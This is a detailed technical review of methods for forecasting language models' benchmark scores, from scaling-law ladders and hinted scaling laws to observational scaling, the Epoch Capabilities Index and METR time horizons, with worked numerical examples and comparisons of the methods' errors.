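Hu and colleagues compared NeuNeu, a network that predicts later accuracy from earlier accuracies and individual token probabilities, with a standard S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. They tested both on new runs, which included models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points and the curve's was 3.56, even though the curve was given the true later loss, which a real forecaster would not have. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed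 curve with a network that uses earlier accuracies, and the rest came from adding the token probabilities.

The comparison doesn't show that NeuNeu would beat a well-built ladder. The S-shaped curve in this test used the average loss on ordinary text, not the loss on the task's own answers, and Hu and colleagues fitted it to runs on 24 datasets rather than to one family of models trained the same way.

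The errors also look less impressive next to a trivial forecast. On MMLU, always predicting the training runs' average score would have given an error of only 3.9 points, because many of these models had similar scores. The S-shaped curve was off by 3.6 points and NeuNeu by 2.0. A two-point error is more impressive on a task where scores range from 20% to 80% than on one where every model scores about 30%.

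NeuNeu's other advantage is that it predicts a range of scores. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. When Hu and colleagues used it to predict which of two runs would finish with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve. Such predictions could help a developer decide which runs to stop early, but not whether to start one, because NeuNeu needs the first fifth of a run as input.

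### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the next step in someone else's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They gave a model a worked solution, from either a human expert or a stronger model, and checked at each token what it predicted would come next.

One measure is how often the actual next token is among the model's top five predictions, and another is how uncertain the model is at each token. The researchers combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare words more weight, to make 80 possible proxy metrics. Calculating these metrics takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer, and they can distinguish models that all score at chance.

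They tested the proxies on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten multiple-choice tasks, they used the first 80,000 training steps to fit a curve that predicts accuracy from the proxy, then checked its prediction at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on pretraining loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

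The proxies were the best predictor on only five of the ten tasks. Their main advantage was avoiding the largest misses. Their worst error was 6.9 points, while each of the other two methods missed by about 13 points on at least one task.

This result is mainly about predicting accuracy from a proxy. Patel and colleagues tested separately whether the proxies can be extrapolated. On six harder reasoning tests, they predicted the proxy's value at about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the range it covered during training. They didn't show that the method forecasts accuracy on those harder tests. They also used only one model size, so it isn't yet known whether the curves carry over from small models to large ones.

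The proxies did work across model sizes for ranking training datasets, which is easier than predicting a score and is all a developer needs to choose between datasets. Patel and colleagues used much smaller models to predict how 25 datasets would rank by the performance of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each. They put more than 85% of pairs in the right order with about 1/100,000 of the large model's training compute. Ranking the datasets equally well by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times more compute than using the proxies.

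### How the forecasts compare

| Forecast | Tasks | How far beyond the fitted data | Average error | When fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI | 1, in six groups of problems | at least 1,000 times the compute | no figure; one group clearly missed | registered before training finished |
| Llama 3, Meta | 1 | 3,800 times for loss, about 50 for accuracy | no figure; slightly too low | possible before training, but no registered forecast |
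| OLMo 2 ladder, Bhagia and colleagues | 8 | about 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points | fitted afterwards |
| Direct formula, Krajewski and colleagues | 12 | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points | fitted afterwards |
| NeuNeu, Hu and colleagues | 66 | up to 5 times, within one run | 2.0 points | fitted afterwards |
| Proxy metrics, Patel and colleagues | 10 | about 18 times, within one run | 2.4 points | fitted afterwards |

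The forecasts in the table are hard to compare directly because their tasks and extrapolation distances differ so much. The three newer methods have the smallest errors, but they also extrapolated the least. The two forecasts that extrapolated furthest have no published error, and each covers a single benchmark.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how far a forecast can reach on tasks where models write out their answers. The researchers held out the model trained with the most compute and predicted its results from the others, then repeated this with fewer and fewer of the others. The forecasts were useful as long as some of the fitted models had at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. When all of them had less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The exact limit is specific to these models and this benchmark,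 but the OLMo ladder still worked reasonably well across a similar gap in compute.

A forecast fitted after the large model's scores are known is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance, even if those scores aren't used in the fitting. Researchers still choose which tasks to include, which loss to use and which small runs to discard, and they can see which choices make the forecast more accurate. When Bhagia and colleagues forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, their error was 16.9% with task loss and 1.4% with the loss on ordinary web text, but task loss did better on HellaSwag. Picking the best loss for each task after seeing the results would make the forecasts look far more accurate than anyone could have made them beforehand. Bhagia and colleagues avoided this in their main result by using task loss for every task, but they chose task loss after comparing the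 options on the target models.

Only the GPT-4 forecast was clearly fixed before the result was known. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before training large models, and hoped that others would do the same. None of the five later forecasts in the table comes with such a registration, although Meta may have recorded its own privately.

The forecasts also reveal little about few-shot learning itself. Bhagia and colleagues put five worked examples in every prompt. Hu and colleagues and Patel and colleagues used tasks from the same benchmark suite, OLMES, so their scores probably come from five-example prompts too. The HumanEval score came from prompts without examples, and neither Meta's account of its forecast nor the main text by Krajewski and colleagues gives the number of examples used. Forecasting a model's score on five-example prompts doesn't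 show how much the examples will help.

To predict how much examples help, a developer could test the same ladder of small models with and without them, forecast the large model's score in each case, and subtract one forecast from the other. If each forecast is typically off by four points and the errors are independent, the predicted benefit will typically be off by nearly six. That is a large error compared with the 15 points that examples added to the largest GPT-3's score on SuperGLUE. The error would be smaller if both forecasts tended to be too high or too low together, which seems likely when they come from the same models, but none of these studies tested this.

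## Why do some forecasts fail, and can they be repaired?

Most of the forecasts with errors of two to four points were for benchmarks on which small models already did better than guessing. Across a wider set of tasks, many scaling curves are too irregular to extrapolate, sometimes because of how researchers trained or tested the small models and sometimes because of the multiple-choice format. Forecasting is hardest when every small model scores close to zero, but researchers have found several ways to get useful information from such models.

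### How often scaling is regular

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 tasks with few-shot prompts. They looked for tasks on which the score y follows a simple function of the loss x on held-out text:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

If the constants a, b and c fit, plotting the score against $e^{cx}$ gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. They sorted the tasks into six patterns:

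| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It stays close to the line |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then climbs along an S-shaped curve |

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. This is not a general success rate for forecasts, because they gave no numerical cut-off for a close fit and relied partly on their reading of the plots. They also counted S-shaped curves as failures, although the standard two-step method uses such a curve.

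Their other finding is more worrying for forecasters because it affects tasks that look regular. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code. Only the text used to measure loss had changed, not the models or their CoQA scores. A model trained on little code has a high loss on code, even if it handles English well.

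Details of the test matter too. On CommonsenseQA, scores in Gadre's experiments changed direction as the loss fell, but scores in similar experiments by Magnusson and colleagues rose smoothly. The two groups used different prompts, architectures and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, Magnusson's models showed no trend, probably because their losses were too similar for one to appear. Lourie and colleagues had to drop one test because the software Gadre's team used had the wrong answers marked as correct.

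Forecasts can also fail when the small models they are based on are poorly tuned. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law for the loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then tested it on models with up to 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size didn't produce a usable law, but 64 produced a rough one and 256 an accurate one.

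Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. About 8% of random settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Poorly tuned small models look worse than they should, which distorts the curve. Better tuning can repair this, but Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors still compound when a developer extends the curve a long way.

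### The wrong options

On a multiple-choice test, even a perfect forecast of the loss on the correct answers doesn't determine accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the wrong options. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, so accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

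Here is an invented question with four options. Their probabilities add up to less than 100% because the model also assigns some probability to other text.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Loss on the correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2.30 | Right |
| Large, first version | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1.61 | Right |
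| Large, second version | 20% | 24% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | Wrong |

Both large models have the same loss on the correct option, much lower than the small model's, but the second has also learned to assign a high probability to one wrong option, so it gets a question wrong that the small model got right.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability is lost this way by calculating, for five families of models, how closely results on each ARC Challenge question tracked training compute. The log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. That fell to about 40% of the questions when they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all the options. Converting this share into right or wrong answers lowered the correlations further. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation lost by including the wrong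 options.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the correct option always gets 20% probability and the strongest wrong option gets 15% on average. The model scores 100% if the wrong option gets 15% on every question, but only 50% if it gets 5% on half the questions and 25% on the other half.

One possible repair is to forecast the probability of every option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which gives some hope that this could work. But they also found that, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they did not show that anyone can extrapolate these curves.

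### Lower loss, worse tuned model

Most people use models that have been instruction-tuned, and a base model with a lower loss doesn't always become a better tuned model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The study used the same instruction data to tune copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining.

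The base model kept improving as it trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But after tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% worse on standard benchmarks, level with the version trained on 1.5 trillion.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models with longer pretraining. Tuning also changes the parameters, so it can damage what a model learned earlier. Suppose that doubling the training text twice lowers the base model's loss from 3.00 to 2.90 and then 2.85, while the damage from tuning grows from 0.05 to 0.08 and then 0.16. The loss after tuning falls from 3.05 to 2.98, then rises to 3.01.

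Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the decline may appear with more training. The decline matters most for small models trained for unusually long.

Other training choices can also make pretraining loss a poor guide to performance after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, on a model with 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.61, did noticeably worse than versions with losses of 2.62 and 2.71. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) link the damage from fine-tuning to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining in *(How)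 Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models whose learning rate was lowered little or not at all often did as well or better after fine-tuning, despite a worse pretraining loss. A developer who wants to forecast a fine-tuned model's performance should therefore fine-tune the small models too and fit the curve to their results.

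### Many attempts at each problem

If every small model scores zero, a curve that stays at zero fits the results as well as one that is about to rise. But a score of zero on an ordinary test often means only that success is rare. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a model attempt a problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first success came on attempt 20,000, they estimated the success rate at 1 in 20,000.

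They trained two families of models on different data and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rates of one with 2.4 billion:

| Task | Family | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | first | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval | second | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding, working out dates | second | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie, naming a film from emojis | second | 0.311% | 0.261% |

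The first forecast is almost exact, but some of that accuracy is probably luck, since the Emoji Movie forecast was about 19% too high. The extrapolation was also short. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so the target used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

The method worked less well on tests of few-shot learning itself. Hu and colleagues used eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, so a model can solve them only by using the examples in the prompt. On five of the tasks, success rates rose faster and faster as models grew, so the standard formula would forecast too little improvement. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded. Hu and colleagues suggest that a second, better mechanism takes over as models grow, but they tested this only by fitting a curve to the same results.

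Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, testing it on 200 such problems takes about 20 million answers. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests either, because a model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time.

### Fine-tuning the small models

A small model that fails at a task with a few examples in the prompt may succeed after training on several thousand. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when larger models would start to succeed without such training. They described the score of a model with pretraining loss L as a flat line followed by a rising one:

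$$\text{score}=A\max(E(D)-L,\,0)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss below which the score starts to rise. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast few-shot performance, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

Suppose the fit gives k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75. With 5,000 fine-tuning examples, scores start to rise at a loss of 2.18, and with 500 they start to rise at 2.06. Extending the curve to five examples gives a predicted starting point of 1.83. A developer could fit this curve using models with losses of 2.0 or higher, all of which fail with five examples in the prompt.

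Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. By that standard, they could forecast the jump on MMLU and GSM8K from models with about a quarter of the necessary compute, and on two other tests from models with about half. That tolerance is wide for forecasts that reach only about two to four times ahead in compute, because by the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering a loss from 1.8 to 1.7 takes about three times as much compute.

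They also tried APPS, a hard programming test on which even the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16% of problems. They forecast that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta released no larger Llama 2 model. Unlike repeated sampling, the method works on multiple-choice tests, but it is better at forecasting when scores will start to rise than how high they will go.

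### Grouping problems by difficulty

A benchmark's average can hide problems that improve at very different times. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard:

| Training compute | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 10²¹ | 90% | 1% | 45.5% |
| 10²² | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| 10²³ | 99% | 40% | 69.5% |

After 10²² operations, the average seems to be levelling off, but only because the easy half has almost no room left to improve.

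Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, had each of their small models attempt every problem 100 times, then grouped problems whose success rates rose similarly. They fitted a separate curve to each group and set aside groups that showed no usable trend. They then predicted the score on the whole test from the predicted score on the remaining problems, using the relationship between the two scores in existing models.

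They used eight small models to forecast the few-shot scores of one with 70 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, and compared their method with four others:

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by difficulty | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| One curve from compute to accuracy | 3.1 points | 6.0 points |
| One curve, with 100 attempts per problem | 5.0 points | 8.8 points |
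| Several power laws joined together | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Two steps, with loss in between | 5.3 points | 9.4 points |

The best argument for this method is that its largest error is small, since a developer doesn't know in advance which benchmark it will forecast worst. But when Xu and colleagues applied the same groups to a model with a different architecture, the average error doubled to 3.1 points and the largest error rose to 8.1.

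The method doesn't directly forecast the problems that small models never solve. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, only 53% of the problems had a usable trend. The forecast for the rest assumes that performance on them will relate to performance on the easier problems as it did in earlier models. If small models solve none of the problems, the method has no groups to fit.

### Hinted scaling laws

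The most recent remedy makes the test easier by a controlled amount. A model that can't solve a problem alone may solve it when given part of the solution, and a slightly better model may need less help. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured small models' scores at many levels of help, then extrapolated to predict a larger model's score without help.

They used three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level H, where zero means no help. Suppose the problem is to find how many rolls a baker has left after baking four trays of twelve and selling 30. The reference solution, with the final answer removed, is "Four trays of twelve make 48 rolls. Subtract the 30 already sold."

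| Hint | How it works | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The prompt includes the first part of the solution | At H = 0.5: "Four trays of twelve make 48" |
| Masking | The prompt includes the solution with random words hidden | At H = 0.5: "Four ■ of ■ make 48 ■. ■ the 30 ■ ■." |
| Logit mixing | A stronger model, the teacher, influences every token of the answer | The teacher makes "48" more likely when the small model is about to write another number |

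Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's own. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the small model scores the wrong one 2 higher while the teacher scores the right one 3 higher. The right token's probability is then 12% at H = 0, 38% at H = 0.5 and 73% at H = 1.

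More help acted much like more compute. In most cases, accuracy rose smoothly with both, and larger models usually stayed ahead of smaller ones at the same level of help. The researchers therefore put both into one formula:

$$\text{accuracy}(C,H)=\max\!\left(F,\;B+\frac{A-B}{1+e^{-(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}\right)$$

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the number of parameters. F is the score that even very weak models get. A and B are the top and bottom of an S-shaped curve, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ set its position and steepness. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts between help and compute.

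Suppose that F = 2%, A = 90%, B = 0, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −35.4. The formula then gives these scores:

| Training compute | No help | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2% | 2% | 26% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 7% | 58% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 26% | 80% |
| 10²³ | 26% (forecast) | | |

The scores without help are all 2%, so they show no trend. The scores with help show that raising H by 0.5 improves the score by the same amount as using 100 times more compute. A model trained with 10²¹ operations scores 26% at H = 0.5, so one trained with 10²³ should reach 26% without help. This forecast works only if the same equivalence holds at larger scales.

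The main test used GSM8K, with five worked examples in each prompt, and Delphi, an open series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Models trained with less than 10²² operations got only 0.5% to 2% of the problems right without help. The teacher, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had the solutions in its prompt. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score, 25.9%, to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models' scores without help gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

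That is an extrapolation over a factor of 1,000 in compute from models that could barely do the task, far beyond what Snell and colleagues managed. The researchers also fitted the formula to nine sets of smaller Delphi models. The average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the biggest model in the fit had only 0.03% of the target's compute.

The researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking, neither of which needs a teacher. They tested this on Delphi and on four post-trained model families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3). For those four families they used AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The averaged forecast was closer to the actual result than the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across all the families and benchmarks they evaluated, hinted forecasts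 had a median error of 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard curve.

Part of that difference arises because the standard curve does badly when it has almost no data to fit. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it forecast a score of almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points. Hints also did better than two more serious alternatives. One counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The other forecast the loss on the solutions and then the score from that loss, and it was off by 16 to 24 points when the researchers fitted both steps to the small Delphi models.

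A hint has to reveal differences between models that all score zero without it. As a check, the researchers gave models the correct answer half the time. Every model that scores zero on its own then scores 50%, so the results still don't show which model is closer to solving the problems.

### The limits of hints

Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions, but stronger AI models wrote them for the other two benchmarks. The researchers used only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed questions that a stronger model could solve. For a task that no existing model can do, people would have to write the solutions.

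Logit mixing requires a teacher that is clearly stronger than the small models and uses the same tokenizer. The researchers had such a teacher for Delphi. For the post-trained families, they used a larger model from the same family, and the forecasts were poor. Logit mixing can also reverse the ranking of models, because the teacher changes a weak model's output more easily when that model doesn't strongly favor particular tokens. With a moderate amount of help from the teacher, small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than larger ones.

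The choice of hint also affects the forecast. For Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were too low and truncation alone gave ones that were too high once the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit. Averaging the two worked well because their errors partly cancelled, which may not happen with other models. Random variation between training runs affects accuracy too. With one run at each compute level instead of up to three, the average error for logit mixing rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, so a developer has to pay for repeated small runs.

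The main results also exclude any combination of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero without help or every model scored above zero. The researchers moved Qwen3 on AIME, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on Humanity's Last Exam, to an appendix, and did not run Qwen3.5 on AIME. Excluding combinations in which every model scored zero removes cases where the right forecast is zero, so the evaluation provides little evidence about how often a method forecasts an ability that doesn't appear.

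Delphi is the only one of the five families built as a series with a single data recipe, and its largest model was already available when the researchers made their forecasts. The 3-point result comes from one series, one benchmark and one target model. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the task. They haven't tested this or tried hints on safety evaluations.

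## Can outsiders forecast a model from the record of earlier ones?

Forecasting a model by first training a series of smaller ones takes a training cluster. People without one have to work from the hundreds of finished models that developers have released. The simplest method is to plot the models' test scores against their training compute and extend the curve. David Owen tried this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). When he extended the curves to ten times more compute, his forecasts were off by an average of about 6 percentage points for a combined score over many BIG-bench tasks, but about 18 points for single tasks. The combined score is easier to forecast because better-than-expected results on some tasks offset worse-than-expected results on others.

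### Predicting one test from others

Such plots mix developers who get very different results from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. They reduced each model's eight scores to three numbers, each a weighted sum of the eight. The three numbers keep about 97% of the variation between models. The first works much like an overall average and keeps nearly 80% by itself. The second gives more weight to reasoning, and the third to programming.
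3. Within each family, they fitted straight lines relating these numbers to the logarithm of training compute.
4. For a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the three numbers.

The lines in the third step differ a lot between model families. A Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ operations reaches 0.12 on the first number. OPT, an older Meta family, would need over 100 times as much compute to reach the same value, if its line continued that far. To put all models on one scale, Ruan and colleagues expressed each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

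They then fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent. The table shows the normalised scores the curves give at three levels of Llama 2 compute. The last two columns show the typical (root-mean-square) error on the stronger models.

| Task | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | Error using abilities | Error using raw compute |
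|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 2% | 11% | 47% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Questions in Persian | 0% | 2% | 19% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 3% | 89% | 100% | 11 points | 25 points |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 10 points | 35 points |

All four curves are smooth, but the subtraction curve rises from 3% to 89% over a tenfold increase in compute. With only a few models spread over that range, the rise would look like a sudden jump.

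These errors don't cover everything an outsider must predict. Ruan and colleagues predicted a strong model's score on subtraction from its measured scores on other tests, so the model already had to exist. To forecast an untrained model, an outsider would first have to predict its scores on those tests by extending the trend line for its family, which adds error. The formulas they registered in May 2024 worked well on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, but also needed those models' standard test scores as input.

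The method is more useful when the new test is expensive to run. AgentBench and AgentBoard measure how well a model acts as an agent over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves without the top tenth of models on each benchmark, then predicted those models' results. Their predictions were off by about 1.5 points for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and by 6 points for GPT-4 on AgentBoard. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had the most weight in the prediction on both, so programming skill was the best predictor of skill as an agent. Some of this accuracy could be luck, because so few models were held out.

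The fitted curves also forecast how much a better few-shot prompt would help. In a chain-of-thought prompt, the worked examples include the reasoning as well as the answers. On GSM8K's math problems, the curves give an accuracy of about 3% with either kind of prompt at 10²² operations of Llama 2 compute. At 10²³ they give 7% with answers only and 19% with reasoning, and at 10²⁴ they give 18% and 64%. Both curves, fitted to weaker models, predicted the accuracy of stronger ones well. A forecaster can therefore sometimes predict the benefit of a prompting method, even when small models barely benefit from it.

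### The best score for a given amount of compute

Ruan and colleagues worked mostly with base models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied post-trained models and estimated near-top rather than average scores for a given amount of pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 existing sets of results with more than 2,000 of their own and fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six tests. At any amount of pretraining compute, 98% of post-trained models should score at or below the curve.

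| Test | Limit at 10²⁴ operations | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with exact constraints) | 83% | Rose early on |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% | Kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Stable |

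To check whether the limits last, Zhang and colleagues divided the results up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to one period and tested it on the next. They counted a limit as stable if the share of new models at or below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This test counts the models that beat the curve but ignores how far above it they score.

The test is also easier than it sounds, because each curve had to hold for only about three more months, and only for amounts of compute that the earlier models already covered. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, not much worse than the 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve. Better evidence comes from 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the original leaderboard. The old limits held for these models, with exceptions mainly on MATH.

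The best score for a given model size can rise even when the best score for a given amount of compute stays stable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the whole record, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH. Newer models of that size usually train on much more text, which probably explains part of the rise.

An outsider who knows that a developer plans to use 10²⁴ operations can expect a score of at most about 83% on IFEval, though a particular model may do much worse. Base models already score close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH, where much depends on tuning that the outsider can't see.

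### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Companies often keep training compute secret, but release dates are public, so many outsiders forecast by calendar date. They need a measure that stays useful for years. Most tests stop being useful sooner, because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them correctly within a few years or even months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by joining 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D:

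$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The slope α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with ability. On a test with D = 2 and α = 4, GPT-4 (ability 1.60) should score 17% and GPT-5 (ability 2.65) should score 93%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The ability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If this trend continued in a straight line, the best model's ability would reach about 4.4 in October 2028. Epoch AI, the research group where several of the researchers work, publishes a rescaled version of this ability scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

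A single index score leaves out differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images. The index is therefore a better guide to a model's general level than to any particular skill. Owen likewise found combined scores easier to predict than scores on single tasks.

Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI also found that the best score on the index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to earlier data and compared how well each predicted the following months. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. On the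 fourth, in which a model has five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. The faster trend is therefore more reliable for forecasting performance in mathematics than on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### METR's time horizon

The evaluation group METR uses a more concrete measure, the length of task that an AI agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

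A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. The agent succeeds on half of such tasks on average, but its success rate varies widely between them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

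METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each one to Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR measured at 5 hours and 20 minutes.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Forecast one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 90 hours |

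The choice of starting year changes a one-year forecast by a factor of almost five. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR measured human times for just five of those.

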